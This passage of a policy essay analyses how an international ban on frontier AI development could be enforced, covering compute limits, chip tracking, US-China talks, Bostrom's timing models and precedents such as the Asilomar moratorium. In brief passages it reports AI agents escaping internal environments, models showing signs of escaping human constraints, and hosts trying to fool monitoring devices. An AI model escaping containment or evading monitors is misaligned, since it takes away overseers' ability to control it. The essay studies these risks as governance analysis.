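| Politics | – | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations |

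All five developments in the "almost impossible" column involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and cannot easily take back. Chips are physical objects, so a state can in principle find and move them. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he gives no dates or probabilities.

Several of the developments make others worse. Smuggled chips, for example, leave no sales records for investigators to follow, and better algorithms become more dangerous as the number of smuggled chips grows. Governments that expect a ban may add to the problem by stockpiling chips. An agreement to ban development once a trigger is met would give every state notice, so the states that signed it would need to start counting chips when they signed, without waiting for the trigger.

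Training spread over many small sites could escape monitoring because each site could fall below the size threshold. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the threshold, or ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that such training produces. A lower threshold would require inspectors to supervise more ordinary computing.

If states stopped trusting the monitoring devices, they could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. But then those chips couldn't run existing models either, so the ban would cost far more.

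### How long a compute limit would last

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today and the law forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup>, the limit in MIRI's draft. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. If algorithmic progress divides the necessary compute by *g* each year, the model slips under the limit after

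*t* = log(*C*/*L*) / log(*g*) years,

where *C* is the compute it takes today and *L* is the legal limit. Here *C*/*L* is 1,000. Estimates of *g* run from 3 to 60.

A run just under that limit would still need approval, so inspectors could stop it if they knew about it. They would no longer be able to see training once it fitted on the 16 H100 chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second and runs at 40% of capacity, the 16 chips can do about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year.

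| Yearly fall in compute needed | Falls under the legal limit after | Takes 16 H100s one year after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 years | 21 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

The 1.5-fold row shows what might happen if restrictions on research worked well, and is not an estimate of actual progress. Slowing progress from 3-fold to 1.5-fold would keep the model above the limit for more than ten extra years, while making the limit ten times stricter would add only about two years at the 3-fold rate.

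Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed 7.2-fold by itself, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a ban could use up two years of the margin with little warning. But researchers made their past progress while they could experiment on ever more chips. Under a ban they would have fewer, and the fastest rates of progress would be hard to sustain unless AI was doing the research.

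Barnett thinks governments will probably not recognise the point of no return as they pass it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to measure whether a system could start developing dangerous successors without human help. He therefore advises acting early, before clear signals appear. This is sensible if the early measures sacrifice little. It is a weaker argument for a measure that sacrifices a lot, such as a halt, because a government would still not know whether it has two years left or ten.

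### The United States and China

Barnett thinks states could build such a system around the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. The two governments have made some progress, but none of it involves inspections.

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and thinks the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while they compete. A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said the talks rest on mutual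 interest, since neither government trusts the other.

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Both governments confirmed the hotline, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it would not reveal what either country was training. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

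The day after the White House announced this, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

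Trump had softened a little by November, when he met Xi in Shenzhen. He still opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), but the two agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without involving a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

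Also in November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative ("Trump on superintelligence", LessWrong, November 2026). The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss the danger openly, but it does not show that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

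The main obstacle is rivalry between the United States and China. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

Countries that distrust each other can still agree to inspections. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites. Inspectors can count chips at a known site much as they counted missiles, but they cannot count copies of a file, so the precedent applies better to a ban on training than to a ban on using a model that already exists. The first START treaty also took from 1982 to 1991 to negotiate. If an AI treaty took that long, the model in the example would fall below the legal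 limit before negotiations ended, assuming the 3-fold rate.

States may also refuse to open military data centres, as Barnett acknowledges. Without a visit, satellite images and records of power supply and chip sales could show that a site is large and busy, but probably not what its chips are computing.

### Building the ability to stop without stopping

Governments could prepare for a ban without imposing one. Barnett recommends that they:

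- locate existing AI chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to carry devices that report where they are;
- keep chip manufacturing in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres;
- develop devices that can distinguish training from inference and withstand attack by a state;
- require developers to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers;
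- exchange information with rival states, such as the locations of major data centres.

None of this would halt development, and most of it would also be useful to a government that only wanted to slow AI down or make developers use certain safety techniques.

AI industry employees asked for something similar in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. They wrote that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI had already called in June for an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins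 Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In an early count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and Google DeepMind's combined. They include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Staff of Elon Musk's xAI were notably absent. The signatories turned to the government because the companies want a neutral party to verify that everyone is slowing down, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

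The signatories agreed on little beyond wanting the option. One OpenAI employee wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Both could sign because the letter did not specify which tools to build, who would control them or when anyone should use them. Governments would have to settle these questions before the tools existed.

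Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures could contain a superintelligence. These are arguments for stopping now, but they are compatible with preparing to stop, because even a ban that began tomorrow would need the same inspectors and chip records.

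### Cost, surveillance and misuse

Barnett says his measures would impose "relatively small costs today" but does not estimate them. Reporting a stock of chips is probably cheap for a company that already keeps accounts. Persuading small buyers to rent chips would be a greater burden, because universities and start-ups would then depend on a few large cloud companies, some of which also develop frontier models.

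Privacy is a bigger concern. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse a system that centralises computing, monitors training and tracks researchers. They answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence without public oversight, perhaps one to ten people might control it. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

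Their answer depends on superintelligence being close. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance now for a benefit that might never come. Some of the measures are also far more intrusive than others. A register of large data centres reveals little about anyone's private life, whereas regularly interviewing researchers about their ideas would restrict a basic freedom. A government could adopt the register and hold off on the interviews until it had decided on a ban.

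Barnett wants the location devices to disable any chip whose location cannot be verified. Whoever controlled that check could switch off another country's computers, not only in an AI emergency but also in a trade dispute. China would have a strong reason to refuse such chips and make its own, which would weaken the concentrated supply chain that Barnett wants to preserve. One remedy would be a device that reports a chip's location but cannot disable it, though inspectors would then have to follow up missing reports themselves.

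American export controls may have a similar effect. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, AsiaOne reported. The controls leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find, but they encourage a second supply chain that would be harder for outsiders to track. Bessent thinks China's supply chain is "probably many years behind".

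### Could enforcement become easier?

Barnett describes a ban becoming harder to enforce over time, but some of his evidence suggests it could become easier. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding old ones. If every new chip reported its location, the trackable share would rise each year as companies replaced their equipment. Scher and colleagues reply that the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share, which is right if there are enough hidden chips to train a dangerous model.

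Political will could also grow. Barnett thinks states that refuse inspections could later accept them, and that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably enforce the rules abroad too. The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI safety repeatedly in 2026, after two years without official talks. This counts against the idea that enforcement can only get harder, though it doesn't show that enforcement has become easier in practice.

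A ban might continue to stop developers from going beyond the current frontier for some years after it could no longer stop others from catching up. The largest training runs are becoming more expensive, and as long as further advances need ever larger data centres, inspectors should be able to detect them. Reproducing what a leading model can already do gets cheaper each year, which makes it easier to hide.

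Governments could follow the trend by comparing the computing power they cannot locate with the amount a dangerous model would need. To keep the same margin, they would have to cut the untracked amount by two-thirds every year at the 3-fold rate of progress, and by more than 98% at the 60-fold rate. Chip tracking can therefore delay the point of no return, but not indefinitely unless research slows too. It would also be useful to know the size of the largest model anyone has trained across separate small sites. If such models stay well behind the frontier, large data centres will remain a good place to enforce a ban.

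Only a trial could show whether inspections would work. The United States and China could each open one civilian data centre to the other's inspectors, who would try to tell from the monitoring devices whether the chips were training a model or running one, while the hosts tried to deceive them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could agree to a trial without committing to a ban. A limit on training would be much easier to trust if the inspectors were usually right, but if the hosts could fool them, the two countries would have to fall back on switching chips off, which neither is likely to accept.

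## Acting early or waiting: what the models of timing say

While a trial of inspections ran, governments would still have to choose between restricting development and letting it continue. Economists and philosophers have built models of such choices. Most of the inputs are guesses, so governments cannot use the models to set a date for restrictions, but they can use them to see which guesses matter most.

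### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has a value of its own when people cannot undo a step and expect to learn more about it later. Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million, and the valley it would flood is worth either nothing or $180 million, with equal chances. Building the dam now gains $10 million on average. Now suppose a survey next year will reveal what the valley is worth, and a year's delay would reduce the dam's worth to $95 million. A government that waits will build only if the valley turns out to be worthless, so it has an even chance of gaining $95 million or nothing, for an average of $47.5 million. That is $37.5 million more than it would gain by building now, and this difference is the *option value* of waiting.

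Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument. Supporters of a ban compare superintelligence to the dam because, they argue, nobody could recall it once it existed. Opponents can reply that a ban is also hard to undo, because research teams disperse and the agencies that enforce the ban have reasons to keep it.

A ban is still easier to undo than an extinction, as MIRI argues. But the dam example also assumes that the survey goes ahead whether or not anyone builds. People learn much of what they know about AI's dangers by training and testing models, and a ban would stop some of that. Option value therefore supports great caution about taking the last step to a system that nobody could control. It is a weaker reason to stop earlier, while developers can still withdraw their models and learn from them.

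### Banning now or banning on a warning

A small model shows how much the choice between acting early and waiting depends on the warning. Suppose advanced AI is dangerous with probability *p*, and that if it is dangerous and nobody stops it, the loss is *L* (here a loss, not a delay). Assume that a ban always prevents the loss and costs *B* whether it comes early or late. If the government waits, it bans development after any warning. A real danger produces a warning in time with probability *d*, and a harmless technology produces a false alarm with probability *f*.

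Banning now costs *B*. Waiting has an expected cost of

*pdB* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

The first term is the cost of a ban after a true warning, the second is the loss when no warning comes, and the third is the cost of a ban after a false alarm. Banning now is therefore better if

*B*(1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*) < *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

The table gives the smallest ratio of *L* to *B* at which an immediate ban is better, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

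| Chance of a timely warning | Danger 1% likely | Danger 10% likely | Danger 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 236 | 22 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 471 | 44 | 5.8 |
| 95% | 1,882 | 172 | 20 |
| 99% | 9,406 | 856 | 96 |

If the danger is 10% likely, the loss must be at least 22 times the cost of a ban to justify a ban when warnings come 60% of the time, and 172 times when they come 95% of the time. That improvement in warning raises the required ratio about as much as cutting the probability of danger from 10% to 1.4%. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a ban because one of them trusts the tests more. False alarms matter less. If half of all harmless technologies triggered one, the required ratio in the 60% case would fall only from 22 to 12.

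Relaxing the two assumptions about the ban moves the ratio in opposite directions. An early ban lasts longer, so it probably costs more. If it costs twice as much as a late one, the ratio in the 60% case rises from 22 to 47. But a late ban may fail because chips and methods have spread, and even an excellent warning system is little help if the government can no longer act on the warning. If a late ban works only half the time, the ratio in the 95% case falls from 172 to 16.

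### Bostrom's case for launching

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues that the ratio of *L* to *B* may be close to one, even if *L* is human extinction. The ratio looks enormous if *B* is only a few years of economic growth, but Bostrom also counts the people who will go on dying of age and disease without superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He was among the first philosophers to warn that AI might destroy humanity, and he still thinks the risk is real.

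His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of people would then die each year, giving a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

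The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If people gained only 20 extra years and no improvement in quality, it would be 33%.

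The 97% follows from what Bostrom counts as the loss from a ban. Compared with a safe superintelligence, a permanent ban takes away 1,360 of the 1,400 years and a catastrophe takes away all of them, so the loss from a catastrophe is only 1.03 times the loss from the ban. During a one-year halt, about 2.5% of people would die and miss the 1,400 years. That is an average loss of 34 years per person, and the loss from a catastrophe would be about 42 times as large. If one year were enough to remove a 10% danger, halting now would be better than waiting for a warning that comes 60% of the time, but not better than waiting for one that comes 95% of the time.

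### How long to wait

Waiting makes sense if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk at launch starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls by a constant percentage each year. If *r* is that rate of decline (as a continuous rate), the wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)),

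or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Each year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so waiting stops being worthwhile once a further year of safety research would improve the odds by less than about that much.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
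| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 16 years | 4.8 years |

The bottom left cell of Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where it should have 31. A reader found the error by recomputing the model, and the formula also gives 31.

The waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often zero when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. A great deal of risk remains when the waits end. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people following the formula would launch as soon as it drops below 19%, however high it was at first.

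Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences. People may care less about the distant future, expect a better life after the launch, and value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. With typical values for all three, someone facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 13 months instead of eight, and would launch at a risk of about 18%.

### A short pause near the end

In a more detailed version, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, so safety researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers hold it back. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the second period, because researchers can then examine the real system and use its help. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three and a half months, then at 25% a year for another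 year, and more slowly after that. These rates would cut the risk by nearly half within 16 months.

In Bostrom's model, if AGI is five years away and safety research before then lowers the risk by 5% a year, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months for someone who puts today's risk at 20%, and 16 months for someone who puts it at 50%. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to speed up AGI if possible and then pause before launching it. In the 20% case, the best plan would be to have AGI at once and then pause for 16 months, which would make the launch 3.7 years earlier than with no intervention.

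This advice depends heavily on the assumption that research is fastest at the end. Amodei's argument that researchers can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023 gives this some support. But a late pause also means containing a dangerous system while people study it. OpenAI's agents got out of internal environments twice in 2026, and someone could steal the weights during the pause. Bostrom considers that the world may become more dangerous once AGI is possible, and he finds that this shortens the best pause. MIRI sees the same danger as a reason never to reach that point.

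Bostrom also models a pause whose length depends on safety tests. The decision-maker initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, and runs a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. In both scenarios, people do better than with a fixed pause, even though the tests are weak. This favours lifting a restriction based on evidence rather than on a set date, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

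### How a pause can do harm

A real pause would be messier than the one in the model, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could go wrong. Some concern timing. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If campaigners call for a pause and no disaster follows, they lose credibility.

A ban could also move development to less careful companies, less cooperative states or secret programmes. If it exempted national security, it would push the work into the military, with less public oversight. Bad rules might also burden useful products without reducing the danger. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Inventors may hold back because of what the law might become, so a vaguely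 worded ban could discourage work it was not meant to stop.

A pause could also leave an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power and better methods that developers could exploit all at once when it ended. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, then after a two-year pause on large training runs, the same chips could do what would have taken nine times as many at the start. Models might then improve in one jump, without giving society time to get used to the stages in between. This is a good objection to a rule that limits only training runs. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, which also restricts chips and research, but those restrictions need a strong control apparatus, which Bostrom also worries about.

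He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium carries more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation, and an international prohibition carries the most risk of becoming permanent, because work could not continue in any country. However, he estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is shorter than most of the pauses he calculates for people who think the risk is high. A pause of 16 months would therefore need government action, which he considers riskier. He accepts that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres were idle.

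### Who counts

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive now. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* view; an *impersonal* view also counts people who might exist later. He posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where many readers objected to this choice. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit added that living people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end.

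Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view as a whole. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", and his earlier work explored the impersonal view, under which even very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Another reader supported him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive is happy.

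The reader who found the slip in the table showed how much this difference matters by assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait then grows from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The wait is at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table.

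The answer shifts so far because waiting a little too long barely lowers life expectancy in Bostrom's model. In the same example, waiting five years instead of eight months lowers life expectancy from 1,121 years to 1,094, or by about 2%, and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 19% to 12%. Even slight concern for later generations, or slight doubt about the 1,400 years, would justify the longer wait. The short waits are therefore much less robust than they look in the table.

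### Is the prize real?

Readers also questioned the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added that in his fuller models it is not always best to launch at once, even if people could live for a billion years.

Critics also complained that Bostrom compares superintelligence with a world in which people go on dying as they do now, although medicine might extend lives without it. In one of his scenarios, in which AGI is already available and today's risk is 80%, a medical breakthrough that nearly ended ageing would lengthen the best pause from 6 to 18 years. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and a reader who expects one should favour a longer pause than his main tables suggest. Others pointed out that life extension might reach only the rich, and that a failed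 launch could leave people in permanent servitude, which some would consider worse than death. In his calculations, Bostrom assumes that everyone gains from success and that a failure kills everyone at once.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Whoever launches superintelligence makes the decision for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for himself. Häggström would want the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had told a reader with a similar concern that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision regardless of who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to act on the result.

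Häggström also calls the focus on existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions others will draw from the paper. Bostrom wrote that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but readers may well drop that qualification. Clark (2026) titled a summary of the paper in *Import AI 445*, a widely read AI newsletter, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

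### Growth, learning and extinction

Economists have reached more cautious conclusions with models that leave out extreme life extension. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that makes many industries more productive but might be misused, when society learns about the danger over time. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Unregulated businesses adopt it too quickly if they do not bear all the damage they cause.

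In their model, faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A more powerful technology does more harm when it goes wrong, so there is more to gain from learning about the risks before adopting it widely. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, which reported on an earlier version of their work, describes their preferred policy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. The result supports introducing AI slowly and selectively, but not banning its development, because the model is about how widely people use a technology that already exists.

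The result also depends on how people learn about harms. Gans shows that if regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in use, faster adoption may be better because the harms come to light sooner. His argument is strongest when people can reverse the adoption, as with biased hiring software or faulty legal advice, which a regulator can withdraw after the first complaints. It fails for a system whose first serious failure would leave no chance to recover.

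Bostrom describes a 2024 model by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. The best length of time depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who are already rich.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, and AI would either multiply their consumption or kill them. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should accept a risk of up to 28% for a tenfold increase and 43% for a hundredfold one. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster (so that tenfold wealth makes an extra dollar worth a hundredth as much), the limits are 13% and 14%, and even unlimited wealth would not justify much more risk. Extra years of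 life do not lose value in this way, so when Jones lets AI reduce deaths as well, the planner accepts far more risk.

### The inputs behind the disagreement

The same starting point can lead to almost any policy. Each row in the table below starts with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year and changes only what the first column describes.

| Change | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bostrom's first timing model) | 8 months | 19% |
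| Today's risk is 50% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Risk falls 1% a year | None | 20% |
| Risk falls 50% a year | 2.6 years | 3% |
| People value each later year 3% less | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Success adds 20 years of life, not 1,360 | 11 years | 6% |
| People give up 10% of life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Only humanity's survival counts; other extinction risk is 1% a year | 8 years | 9% |
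| Only humanity's survival counts; other extinction risk is 0.1% a year | 29 years | 1% |

The last two rows replace the yearly chance that a person dies with the far lower yearly chance that humanity dies out from some other cause, so there is less to lose by waiting. This assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove those other dangers.

Some of the disagreement between Bostrom and MIRI is about facts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster, and MIRI's researchers think solving alignment may take decades. If, in line with these views, today's risk is 95% and falls by only 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 31 years, even though it ignores future generations. That is about as long as the halt MIRI expects.

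Better evidence could narrow the dispute over the speed of safety research, but nobody has a reliable measure of that speed. AI agents have had encouraging success at reducing known failures in small models, but this does not show by how many percentage points the risk from a superintelligence has fallen. Evidence will not settle how much future people matter, or how much risk one generation may take on behalf of the next.

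Bostrom's formula also leaves out the point of no return. It assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, but a government that wants to wait 11 years may lose the power to do so after two. Preparing to enforce a ban keeps the longer wait possible, and the earlier model gives a rough estimate of what such preparation is worth. Suppose the danger is 10% likely, the loss is 100 times the cost of a ban, and there is a 95% chance that a warning comes in time. If efforts to track chips and train inspectors raised the chance that a late ban works from 50% to 90%, the expected loss would fall by 3.8 times the cost of the ban. On those figures, a government that has decided to wait should be willing to spend heavily on preparing to enforce a ban.

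## Technologies restricted before they did harm

People have sometimes restricted a technology before it hurt anyone, and those decisions are the closest we have to a real test of the models of timing. Biologists restricted recombinant DNA in 1974, and governments restricted blinding laser weapons and human cloning in the 1990s. The latest case is mirror life, a hypothetical form of life that many biologists don't want anyone to create.

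### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes a fear that the altered bacteria might transmit cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or done the experiments that could rule it out.

In July 1974 a committee of biologists who did this research themselves, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked researchers worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Researchers widely complied, though no law required them to. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the committee also called for an international meeting,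 which took place in California on 24–27 February 1975.

The participants replaced the moratorium, which had lasted seven months, with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the better the laboratory had to be sealed and the weaker the bacteria had to be, so that any that escaped would die. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

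The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many said they would follow them.

The danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In a test published in 1979, researchers fed mice bacteria that contained the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and none of the mice became infected. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines that year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Laboratories have used the technique routinely since then without causing the feared outbreaks.

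With hindsight, the 1976 rules were stricter than necessary, and they hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military site, because the rules required a maximum-containment laboratory. A rival group avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals. Work on tumour viruses also slowed. Nobody has a good estimate of the total harm, but it was probably modest for patients, who could still get insulin from pigs and cattle until the human version was approved in 1982.

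The moratorium itself is easier to defend because it was short and covered only some experiments, and the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the techniques had "as yet" no practical application. The NIH could also loosen the rules as evidence came in. A permanent ban based on the same evidence would have deprived the world of synthetic insulin and many later medicines.

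### Blinding laser weapons

Armies had used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs for years before anyone proposed a treaty against using them to blind people. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it. By 1995, the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes.

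Unlike the biologists of 1974, the negotiators had little doubt about the harm. Eye doctors knew from accidents what a laser does to the retina, and no treatment could restore the sight of a soldier with severe damage. The negotiators disagreed about whether blinding an enemy was worse than wounding or killing one by other means. The American government opposed a ban until September 1995, when it adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind permanently. In October the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a protocol in Vienna, nine years after Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue. It came into force in 1998, and the United States joined in 2009.

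The protocol bans states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as a loss of vision that cannot be corrected and leaves a person with less than 20/200 sight in both eyes. It has no inspectors, and it does not ban states from developing, producing or possessing such weapons. It also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind them by accident while serving another purpose.

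No army is confirmed to have blinded people on a large scale with these weapons, and the United States cancelled its rifle-mounted laser. The protocol probably helped, but armies also gave up very little, because they kept their other lasers and had many other ways to disable an enemy.

### Human reproductive cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Most cloned embryos die, and many of the animals born have serious defects, so safety alone was a strong argument against trying the method on people. Many people also objected that cloning a person would be wrong even if it were safe.

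President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within two weeks of the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and in January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a protocol against human cloning for signature. Britain later closed a gap in its law in less than three weeks. On 15 November 2001 a court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos, and by 4 December Parliament had made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place such an embryo in a woman. Scientists could still study cloned embryos in the laboratory, so courts had a clear line to apply between research and implantation.

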